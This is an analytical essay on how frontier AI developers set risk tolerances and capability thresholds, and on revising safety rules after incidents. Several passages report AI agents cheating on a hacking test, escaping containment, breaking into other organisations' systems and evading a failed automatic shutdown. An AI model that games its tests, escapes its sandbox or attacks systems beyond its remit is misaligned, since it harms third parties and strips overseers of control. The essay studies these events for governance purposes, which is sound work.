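**OpenAI** wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to satisfy Californian and European rules. Its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion match those in California's frontier AI law. They determine which harms count as severe, but they don't limit how often such harms may happen. The insurer would be in the same position if it had defined a serious disclosure but not set a limit of "one in ten years".

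OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is much more specific about capabilities. In the third and highest tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. To decide whether a model has reached a tier, OpenAI uses test results along with "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find ways to get more out of it. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes acted as though the model had crossed it.

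Judgment of this kind is reasonable while tests are imperfect, but it makes OpenAI's decisions hard to predict. OpenAI considers the probability and scale of harm and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't say what those levels are. More usefully, it commits to recording why it accepts a risk and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The insurer's record similarly lists the assumptions behind its restriction.

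OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dollar figure is at least a hundred times the financial loss in the newer document. OpenAI says the two documents serve different purposes. OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

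**Anthropic** changed its approach in February 2026 with the third version of its voluntary policy (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. The current version, 3.4, of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The "strong argument" standard is one of the recommendations, which Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following on its own.

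One of the four thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A developer of such a model should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". How much added risk this allows depends mostly on the meaning of "significantly". If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, one reader might call an increase to 2 in 10,000 significant because it doubles the danger, and another might dismiss it because it adds only 1 in 10,000.

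Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it. It promises to publish a risk report every three to six months that describes the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. This fits the view of Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues that people accept options rather than risks. Weighing risk against benefits also means a model with large enough benefits could pass at almost any level of risk.

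**Google DeepMind's** Critical Capability Levels mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company defines neither term. Google DeepMind sets no acceptance criteria for models that might pursue goals of their own, because it considers its capability levels for them exploratory. It is more precise about theft, recommending how strongly to protect a model at each capability level, using a scale from the research organization RAND, and giving reasons. It does not state what probability of severe harm it would accept.

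### An evaluation of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, one researcher gave every company a first score from 0 to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

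Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18% and the lowest score, Cohere's, was 8%. The results for setting a risk tolerance were worse:

| What the evaluation looked for | What it found |
| --- | --- |
| All criteria for setting a tolerance, combined | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, the other nine below 10% |
| A tolerance described at least in words | Eight of twelve scored 25% or more; Meta led with 75%, and Google DeepMind scored 10% |
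| A tolerance that combines probability and severity | Nobody scored above 10% |
| Outside guidance or public input on the tolerance | Nearly all scored 0%; Google DeepMind scored 10% |

Meta did best at describing harms because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI defines severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Like OpenAI, it gives figures for the harm but doesn't set a maximum probability.

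Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation covers companies' documents, not their conduct. A developer might be more careful in private than its framework suggests, or less careful, as when xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. The researchers also gave credit for making a commitment, however poor its content, so a company that openly accepted a 10% yearly chance of a thousand deaths would have scored higher on risk tolerance than one that said nothing.

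The scores also depend on judgments that other assessors would make differently. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework, which came third. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, whose lead author also worked on the evaluation. Stelling and colleagues disclose these connections and publish their reasons for every score. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten.

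A more basic objection is that AI developers can't yet meet standards that aviation reached after decades of accidents and records. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, but they calculate that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, so the objection is stronger there.

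The objection doesn't excuse the low scores for stating a tolerance, because a tolerance is a preference. A company can say it would refuse a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing 50 deaths without knowing whether its model exceeds that level. Companies are more likely to be silent because any figure would look terrible in a headline and might be used against them in court. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to make few precise promises.

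### When crossing a threshold is expensive

A threshold that triggers burdensome safeguards gives the developer an incentive to conclude that no model has crossed it. Anthropic has said it faced this incentive. It can affect even honest people's judgment. If the evidence is ambiguous, and one reading means months of extra security work while competitors release their models, people will look harder for flaws in that reading.

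The evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold is often ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. If it had, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case about the danger of the model pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic added that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that the threshold had been reached, and that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

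Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This weakened its incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would have to do much of the work anyway.

The definition of this threshold has changed too. One way to cross it is now for the pace of AI progress to double, at least partly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective computing power, doubling the pace means 9 × 9, or an 81-fold increase, in one year. In April the company clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a model does not cross the threshold if other factors slow progress by as much as AI speeds it up.

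Anthropic publishes these changes and explains the July one. It wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, which a constant pace would not indicate. The explanation is sensible, but a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it will have trouble showing that convenience played no part. The company would be more convincing if it settled the definition, or let an outsider revise it, before running the tests. A very precise capability threshold can also leave the tolerance for risk unstated, since an 81-fold increase does not measure the chance of a catastrophe.

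Developers do sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. Intermediate thresholds with less demanding safeguards would make such announcements easier, and Anthropic suggests adding some for automated research. Who decides also matters. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue.

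### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as existing tools or competitors' models. If anyone can already get the same dangerous help from another company's model, a new release may add little risk.

Anthropic uses this idea to explain why it no longer promises to keep its own risk at an acceptable level regardless of what others do. If one careful developer paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

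The argument depends on claims that are hard to check, for instance that a pause would not lead competitors or governments to slow down too. Every developer also has a commercial interest in believing them. And if two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can point to the other and truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make little difference.

Total risk can also rise while every company respects its limit. Suppose each new model may raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by at most 10% over what existing models already make possible. After 20 releases by various developers, the chance could be

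1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times

what it was at the start. Nobody would have broken the rule, because each release became part of the baseline for the next.

A fixed baseline prevents this. In its second tier for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can replace rare specialists whom a team would have needed if it had only, for example, the best AI models of 2023. Under either comparison, a model that matches a dangerous competitor still counts as dangerous. But the company then has to decide whether to hold back a model when doing so may not reduce the danger much.

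Some frameworks also use other companies as a baseline. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both had clauses that let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Meta's commitment to stop development applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, a condition that neither model would meet if two companies reached the same capability at the same time.

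Anthropic's current policy lets the company consider marginal risk, the risk its own models add, but sets conditions. The company has to report the absolute risk from its models even when it thinks its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company must describe its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, then have to approve the report.

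Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will match their safeguards or delay until it can. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure is greatest, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. No single company can limit the total risk in such a race. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers.

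### Who chose the levels

The frameworks describe who approves a decision in more detail than who chose the acceptable level of risk. OpenAI lists internal research, academics, independent experts, an industry body and government agencies as sources for identifying severe risks. Several OpenAI executives and the company's Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the framework, the legal department oversees the process, and two boards or their committees receive the important changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

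Neither company describes asking these people what probability of catastrophe they would accept, so readers can't tell how any such question was worded, or whether the answers differed or were tested. The people who would bear the harm have no stated role in setting the acceptable level of risk. Almost all developers scored 0% for outside guidance, which suggests that the other developers' frameworks are no more informative. The European code requires companies to describe whether and how outside input, including from governments, influences their decisions to go ahead, but a company can comply by describing a process in which outsiders have little influence.

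The scenarios the developers had in mind are easier to find out. Meta describes concrete threat scenarios, such as a model that breaks into a fully updated corporate network from start to finish without human help. xAI sets out five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. These scenarios help readers understand the thresholds, but a list of them can leave out important harms.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Comparing them to a famous event helps readers imagine the severity, since most people have no feeling for a million deaths. It may also draw attention to sudden disasters at the expense of harms that build up slowly. OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths likewise applies to a single incident, so a chatbot that contributed to hundreds of suicides in separate conversations would not reach it.

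Recent incidents can also influence the frameworks. OpenAI reassesses its framework at least once a year and may consider incidents elsewhere in the industry when it does. It should learn from them, but the framework has no step for separating a better estimate of risk from a change in how much risk people will accept.

### Shared limits and the case for numbers

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on common limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

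They favor measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that a model's general intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the best thing to track across companies. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Developers would commit to stopping at an agreed limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

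In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the whole proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

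A limit on perplexity per token is also hard to apply across companies, because they divide text differently into tokens, the fragments that models read. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Log-perplexity is the total surprise in a text divided by the number of tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 700, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their scores are 0.70 and 0.54. The second model would seem to have gone far past a limit that the first had only just reached. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, provided that the companies also agreed on which text to use and kept it out of their training data.

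A shared perplexity limit would still be a capability threshold. It would cap how good a model may become at prediction without setting an acceptable chance of disaster at that level. Its main advantage is that companies could check it early and would have less room to reinterpret it under pressure. OpenAI seems to want that kind of clarity from governments too. In a separate policy statement, it asks them for shared safety bars that determine when and how development should slow or stop.

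The main alternative to a numerical limit is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats such arguments as a long-term goal and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and that auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to let development continue. Companies could then go on taking the same risks with the auditors' approval. The same worry applies to Anthropic's "strong argument" unless someone independent decides what counts as strong.

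A limit on the probability of harm would express an organization's tolerance directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right, but that is no reason to avoid a numerical limit. The chance that an aircraft fails also depends on its engineers, and they have to meet a numerical limit on it.

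A better objection is that a developer could meet a probability limit by choosing convenient assumptions. In the cyberattack example, assuming 20 groups of attackers instead of 200 makes the estimated risk ten times smaller, and nobody may be able to prove which figure is right. For now, this is a good reason not to let such an estimate decide a release by itself, but a weaker reason to leave the tolerance unstated. If a developer published a limit of 1 in 1,000 and its experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it would have to explain which estimates it believed before going ahead.

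## Revising thresholds after an incident

In the days after a serious incident, the board, the customers and the press all want a new rule before anyone knows what went wrong. An organization can act immediately without setting its long-term policy that week if it decides the emergency measure, the threshold and the tolerance separately.

### A procedure for the first weeks

A sensible order is:

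1. Impose a temporary restriction with an end date.
2. Investigate the cause, and look for earlier cases of the same fault.
3. Update the risk estimate.
4. Work out whether a safeguard failed or the threshold was wrong.
5. Only then ask whether the tolerance itself should change.

Suppose the illustrative insurer learns that its agent has sent a customer's new address to her former partner, even though an employee read the reply first. A fifth of the agent's replies use a customer's file, and these account for nearly all the disclosures. The insurer could assign these replies to employees for six weeks while the agent keeps answering the rest under full review. Employees would write about 46,000 replies, at a cost of about $115,000 more than if the agent drafted them.

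If the old estimates are right, this makes customers slightly less safe. Employees would send private data to the wrong customer about 0.023 times in six weeks, compared with 0.0023 for the reviewed agent. But the disclosure may have come from a fault that affects many customers. If the fault causes ten disclosures a year, the agent would make about 1.15 in the same six weeks. The restriction prevents disclosures on average if the chance of such a fault is above

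(0.023 − 0.0023) / (1.15 − 0.0023) ≈ 0.018, or about 2%.

Just after the incident, the chance is almost certainly higher than that. Once investigators have ruled out or repaired the fault, the restriction does more harm than good, so it needs an end date. Anyone who wants to extend it should have to ask for another fixed period and say what they still need to find out.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving systematically and to study the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In its investigation, the insurer would also search its old logs for the same fault, which may turn up disclosures nobody had noticed. Finding them would raise the estimate for past years, but it wouldn't mean the agent had got worse. Under American aviation guidance,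 investigators should focus on what went wrong rather than on who made the error. An employee who expects to be blamed for approving the reply has a good reason not to report the next near miss.

Staff then update the estimate, using the cause if they have found it and the gamma-Poisson formula if they haven't. Their findings determine what needs to change:

| What the investigators find | What to change |
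| --- | --- |
| A safeguard was switched off, or missed what it was supposed to catch | Repair the safeguard and test it |
| The safeguards worked as specified, but the agent makes more mistakes than staff had estimated | The restriction, and perhaps the margin between threshold and tolerance |
| Nobody had set a tolerance for this kind of harm | Hold a session to set one |
| Everything worked, and the estimate still looks right | Nothing |

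The last row is hard to defend in public. But a board that accepts one disclosure in ten years has accepted that disclosures will sometimes happen, and even an agent that averages 0.02 disclosures a year has about a 6% chance of making at least one in three years.

If the directors still want a stricter tolerance, they should answer the original questions again in private and then compare their new reasons with their old ones. The managers near hurricanes held extra cash for up to 21 months, so directors who answer after three months may still be reacting to the shock. The insurer can hardly leave the question open for two years, but it could adopt a stricter answer provisionally and ask again after that time.

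### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that was looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI had given the agents weaker safeguards than its products have, to see what they could do.

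OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, the company opened a security investigation into a related problem. It made repairs, lifted its restriction before finishing the investigation, and resumed the tests. The leaders of that response didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the decisive alert until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

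OpenAI was more cautious the second time. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company halted research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, which the press reported as a rewrite.

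OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. It therefore uses about a sixth of the total computing for that work, and a smaller share of the company's computing as a whole. Constantin reports, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, that the model that broke out had not been monitored this way because the company had underestimated it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing another model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold.

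On 20 September, a different research model gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run by hand. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

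The first pause had lasted two weeks, but OpenAI said this one would end "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company also delayed a newer version of Astra that its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Training restarted on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story on KSL.

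On 18 November, OpenAI set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training now runs without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

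The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. In September, someone could have given it 18 minutes after the model got out, so a working shutdown would have cut the total from nearly three hours to less than 20 minutes, most of it spent on detection. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, so regular drills would be better evidence that the new one works than its specified speed.

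### What the breach revealed and what tests had already shown

Astra played no part in the breach. OpenAI's August tests of Astra would have justified stronger safeguards even if no agent had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI learned from the breach that it was monitoring too few of its runs, that its isolation was weaker than it had thought, and that warnings did not reach the people who needed them. It also learned that its models would attack a company without being told to. An ordinary capability test can't show this, because it measures what a model can do when asked.

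OpenAI then turned that last finding into a test, giving models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, the released model GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the trials, and Astra never did. A repeatable measurement like this is much more useful than the memory of one bad week. But the test was modelled on the last incident, and OpenAI had concentrated on this behavior when training Astra. The September incident came less than three weeks after OpenAI published the result, and it involved a different model and situation.

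OpenAI cited both the breach and the Astra tests as reasons for its August measures, but for some measures one reason is clearly stronger than the other. The tests alone would justify stricter isolation for Astra. The breach is the better reason for monitoring all training and evaluation with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed below the Critical threshold. Either could justify changing the Preparedness Framework.

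Whether the threshold itself failed is disputed. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, several experts argue that the breach showed Critical ability. If so, the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, concedes that the definition of Critical leaves room for doubt, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the breach may not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't answer when asked whether the models met the definition.

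If the models did meet OpenAI's highest threshold, the company failed to apply it. If they didn't, a model below that threshold still broke into another company, so OpenAI needed strong safeguards well before that point. OpenAI says the safeguards on its products would have prevented the breach. If so, the company had the right safeguards but didn't use them on its own research. That fits the first row of the table, and the remedy would be to extend those safeguards to research rather than set a new threshold.

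### Whether OpenAI did too much or too little

The case that OpenAI did too little rests mainly on what happened next. The second escape came 23 days after the large run restarted. In October, three weeks after the second restart, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. These outsiders found them after OpenAI had decided it was safe to resume, though such testing is meant to find vulnerabilities, and their number doesn't show how serious they were. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal view published in Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators of the July breach called the breach a major warning shot and possibly the last.

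There is less evidence that OpenAI overreacted. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. If so, OpenAI may have needed better guardrails rather than a pause, but Anthropic's agents also escaped a test environment and broke into three organizations. OpenAI says its new security work caused "great cost and delays" but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot compare the cost with the risk it removed.

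The response cut the time the agents were online before the decisive alert from eleven days in July to 15 minutes in September.

A count of incidents is less informative, because companies find more incidents when they search their records. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI disclosed six more cases on 16 September, when it was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. These numbers can't show whether the agents were getting worse.

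The public evidence isn't enough to settle the question. The claim that OpenAI's product safeguards would have prevented the breach comes from OpenAI's own tests. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the planned repairs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI also hasn't published an estimate of how likely another breach was before and after the changes.

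OpenAI never said how often it would accept a breach of this kind. If it had written in June that it would tolerate one break-in at another company every ten years, the events of that summer would have been strong evidence that it had exceeded that limit. Without such a figure, its "higher bars" could mean that it now thinks the danger is greater, that it will accept less danger, or both.

A smaller case earlier in the year went more smoothly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to build new tests, then restored limited access. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it made the first controls deliberately strict and later adjusted them to interrupt legitimate work less often. Temporary restrictions are meant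 to be loosened in this way as evidence comes in. But what OpenAI learned from this model did not prevent the much larger problem with other models, which it detected the day before it published this account on 20 July.

### Samsung's restriction on chatbots

A company that only uses AI usually has an easier problem. In the spring of 2023, Samsung's chip division let its employees use ChatGPT. Within weeks, the South Korean press reported that engineers had pasted confidential source code and the contents of a meeting into it. Samsung first limited how much text employees could enter. Then, in a memo that Bloomberg reported in May, it barred generative AI tools from company devices and internal networks. Samsung said the ban was temporary and would last until it had prepared a secure way to use such tools, but gave no end date.

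In November 2023, Samsung announced its own model, Gauss, which employees were already using for work such as writing emails and code. A year later, it said that about 60% of the software developers in its consumer devices division regularly used its coding assistant. The ban on outside chatbots had led Samsung to replace them rather than simply allow them again.

Samsung needed to investigate far less than OpenAI did. Anyone could have known before the leak that text typed into a public chatbot goes to another company's servers. The leak showed that engineers would paste in secrets anyway, and an internal tool removes most of that danger without changing the company's tolerance for leaks. OpenAI couldn't solve its problem by switching suppliers, because its own models had caused it.

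Samsung could also afford to build a model. If the illustrative insurer banned chatbots until a secure tool was ready, and nobody had the job of finding one, the temporary ban could last for years while employees used chatbots on their phones. The insurer should name someone to buy the tool and give that person a deadline.

### Sixteen years after San Bruno

Even regulated industries, which have had longer to learn from their disasters, don't always finish the procedure. In 2010, a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. According to a July 2026 survey by SCE, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E, the state's utilities commission responded with a formal risk assessment process, which has produced detailed models and made the companies' safety plans easier to compare. In 2016, commission staff acknowledged that the state also needed standards for how much risk to tolerate.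 The commission later took up the question, postponed it and moved it to a new proceeding, and in 2026 California still has no explicit tolerance standard.

The disaster therefore led to better risk estimates but not to a decision about how much risk was acceptable. One likely reason is that improving a model is technical work that nobody objects to, whereas an official who proposes an acceptable number of deaths will have to defend it to the victims' families. A company that spends years refining its AI risk scores may likewise be avoiding having to state and defend how much harm it would accept.

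The survey also describes how airlines regularly review the thresholds they set for their own operations. They use accident data, new technology, changes in regulation and internal audits, so accidents are one input to a review that would take place anyway. The survey acknowledges that famous accidents and media coverage can change how much risk regulators and companies tolerate, but it doesn't suggest a way to tell when such a change is justified.

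Its main argument is that regulators in aviation and nuclear power pay special attention to catastrophes instead of managing only the expected loss. The aviation limits support this, since they become much stricter as accidents get worse. But the utilities have a financial stake, because giving catastrophes extra weight would justify more safety spending, on which they can often earn a return. The commission should check the argument against sources that don't stand to gain from it.

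### Hasty rules and rare chances

Scholars disagree about whether the aftermath of an incident is a dangerous time or the best time to make rules. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that alarm can reinforce itself. Some people repeat a warning because they take other people's concern as evidence. Others go along with it because doubting it would make them look callous. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, and activists or companies with something to gain can keep the process going.

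In "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein discuss Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State beside buried chemical waste. They argue that the alarm there went far beyond the evidence of harm to health and helped produce a costly national law in 1980 on cleaning up waste sites. A law stays in force after the alarm has faded, so the country can keep paying for a mistaken judgment for decades. The social pressure they describe also operates in boardrooms, where a director who questions a ban on AI the week after a leak may seem not to care about the victims.

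The political scientist Thomas Birkland takes a more hopeful view in *After Disaster* (1997). He uses "focusing event" to mean a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Such an event can break a deadlock by drawing attention to a problem that specialists already understand. Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress passed a law the next year. Birkland doesn't claim that every disaster leads to reform, since much depends on whether organized groups have proposals ready.

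The crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 shows why choosing between these views is hard. Many people suspected a bomb, and the government tightened airport security, which Kuran and Sunstein present as a hasty response. Investigators later concluded that fuel vapor in a tank had exploded, so the crash was not evidence of weak security. Yet airport security was in fact weak, and in 2001 hijackers passed through it and killed almost 3,000 people.

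The two positions are compatible if they apply to different kinds of rules. Birkland's argument is strongest when people had documented a problem before the event and lacked only the attention or money to fix it. Kuran and Sunstein's warning is most relevant when the event is the only evidence. An organization can tell which situation it is in by keeping a list of the safeguards its staff would add with the budget, and the reasons for each. If the illustrative insurer's engineers had asked for a check on the recipient's identity two years before a leak, the leak is a good occasion to approve it. A proposal that nobody had thought of before the headlines should wait for the investigation.

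In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also says that its investigations of the breach and other misbehavior show why the whole industry needs stronger standards. Kuran and Sunstein would be suspicious, since such standards would bind OpenAI's competitors too. But METR has documented dozens of cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies, so the proposal doesn't depend on one vivid event.

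The evidence that organizations tend to neglect rare dangers during quiet periods is also a reason to act on some lessons quickly. Organizations can repair known faults at once, but they should take longer to decide on a stricter tolerance, because it will govern many future decisions that have nothing to do with the incident.

### Triggers, scheduled reviews and expiry dates

An organization can reduce the pressure to improvise by agreeing in a calm period which events will trigger which responses. For example, when OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Because pausing is the default when staff are unsure, nobody has to argue for it during an emergency.

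The insurer could base a trigger on near misses. Its reviewers should catch about two disclosures a year, or one every six months. Suppose that catching several in one quarter automatically stops the agent from using customers' files until staff have investigated:

| Trigger | False alarms if the rate stays at two a year | Average time to notice if the rate rises to eight a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
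| Three in a quarter | About one every 17 years | About 9 months |
| Four in a quarter | About one every 140 years | About 21 months |

The lower trigger is clearly better here, since noticing the problem a year earlier is worth an unnecessary investigation every 17 years. But it also gives a manager who has already seen two near misses this quarter a reason not to record the third, so someone who doesn't report to that manager should do the counting.

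Triggers also work only for events that people have foreseen and described precisely. The dispute over whether the breach met OpenAI's definition of Critical shows how much disagreement a vague definition allows. OpenAI's later proposal is promising because it would require a check whether or not anything had gone wrong. Under the proposal, a frontier reinforcement learning run could continue only if it had structured safety documentation.

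Scheduled reviews can catch problems that no trigger covers, such as a slow rise in bad advice to customers who write poor English. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under European rules, to reconsider its safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report when further training changes what the model can do or when new integrations increase the risk. This second requirement matters because AI companies can change a great deal in six months. OpenAI's second pause came less than four months after the first signs of trouble in late May.

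A review can become a formality in which people approve last year's numbers, or it can turn into a discussion of the latest incident. To avoid that, the insurer could start each review with the scenarios for which it has no recorded incidents and discuss the recent leak last.

A rule with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, so its supporters have to make their case again after the shock has passed. This doesn't guarantee real reconsideration. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave some of the government's new surveillance powers an expiry date, then made most of them permanent before they ran out. A useful safeguard could also lapse in a quiet year because people have forgotten why they needed it, just as Americans in flooded towns gave up their extra insurance within nine years although the danger of flooding hadn't changed.

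Expiry dates therefore suit emergency restrictions and tolerances that a board has tightened soon after an incident, but not repairs. If the insurer fixes the fault that mixed up customers with the same name, it has no reason to let the fix expire. When a restriction has an end date, the record should state the reasons for the restriction and the evidence that would justify renewing it, so that people who weren't there can decide whether to.

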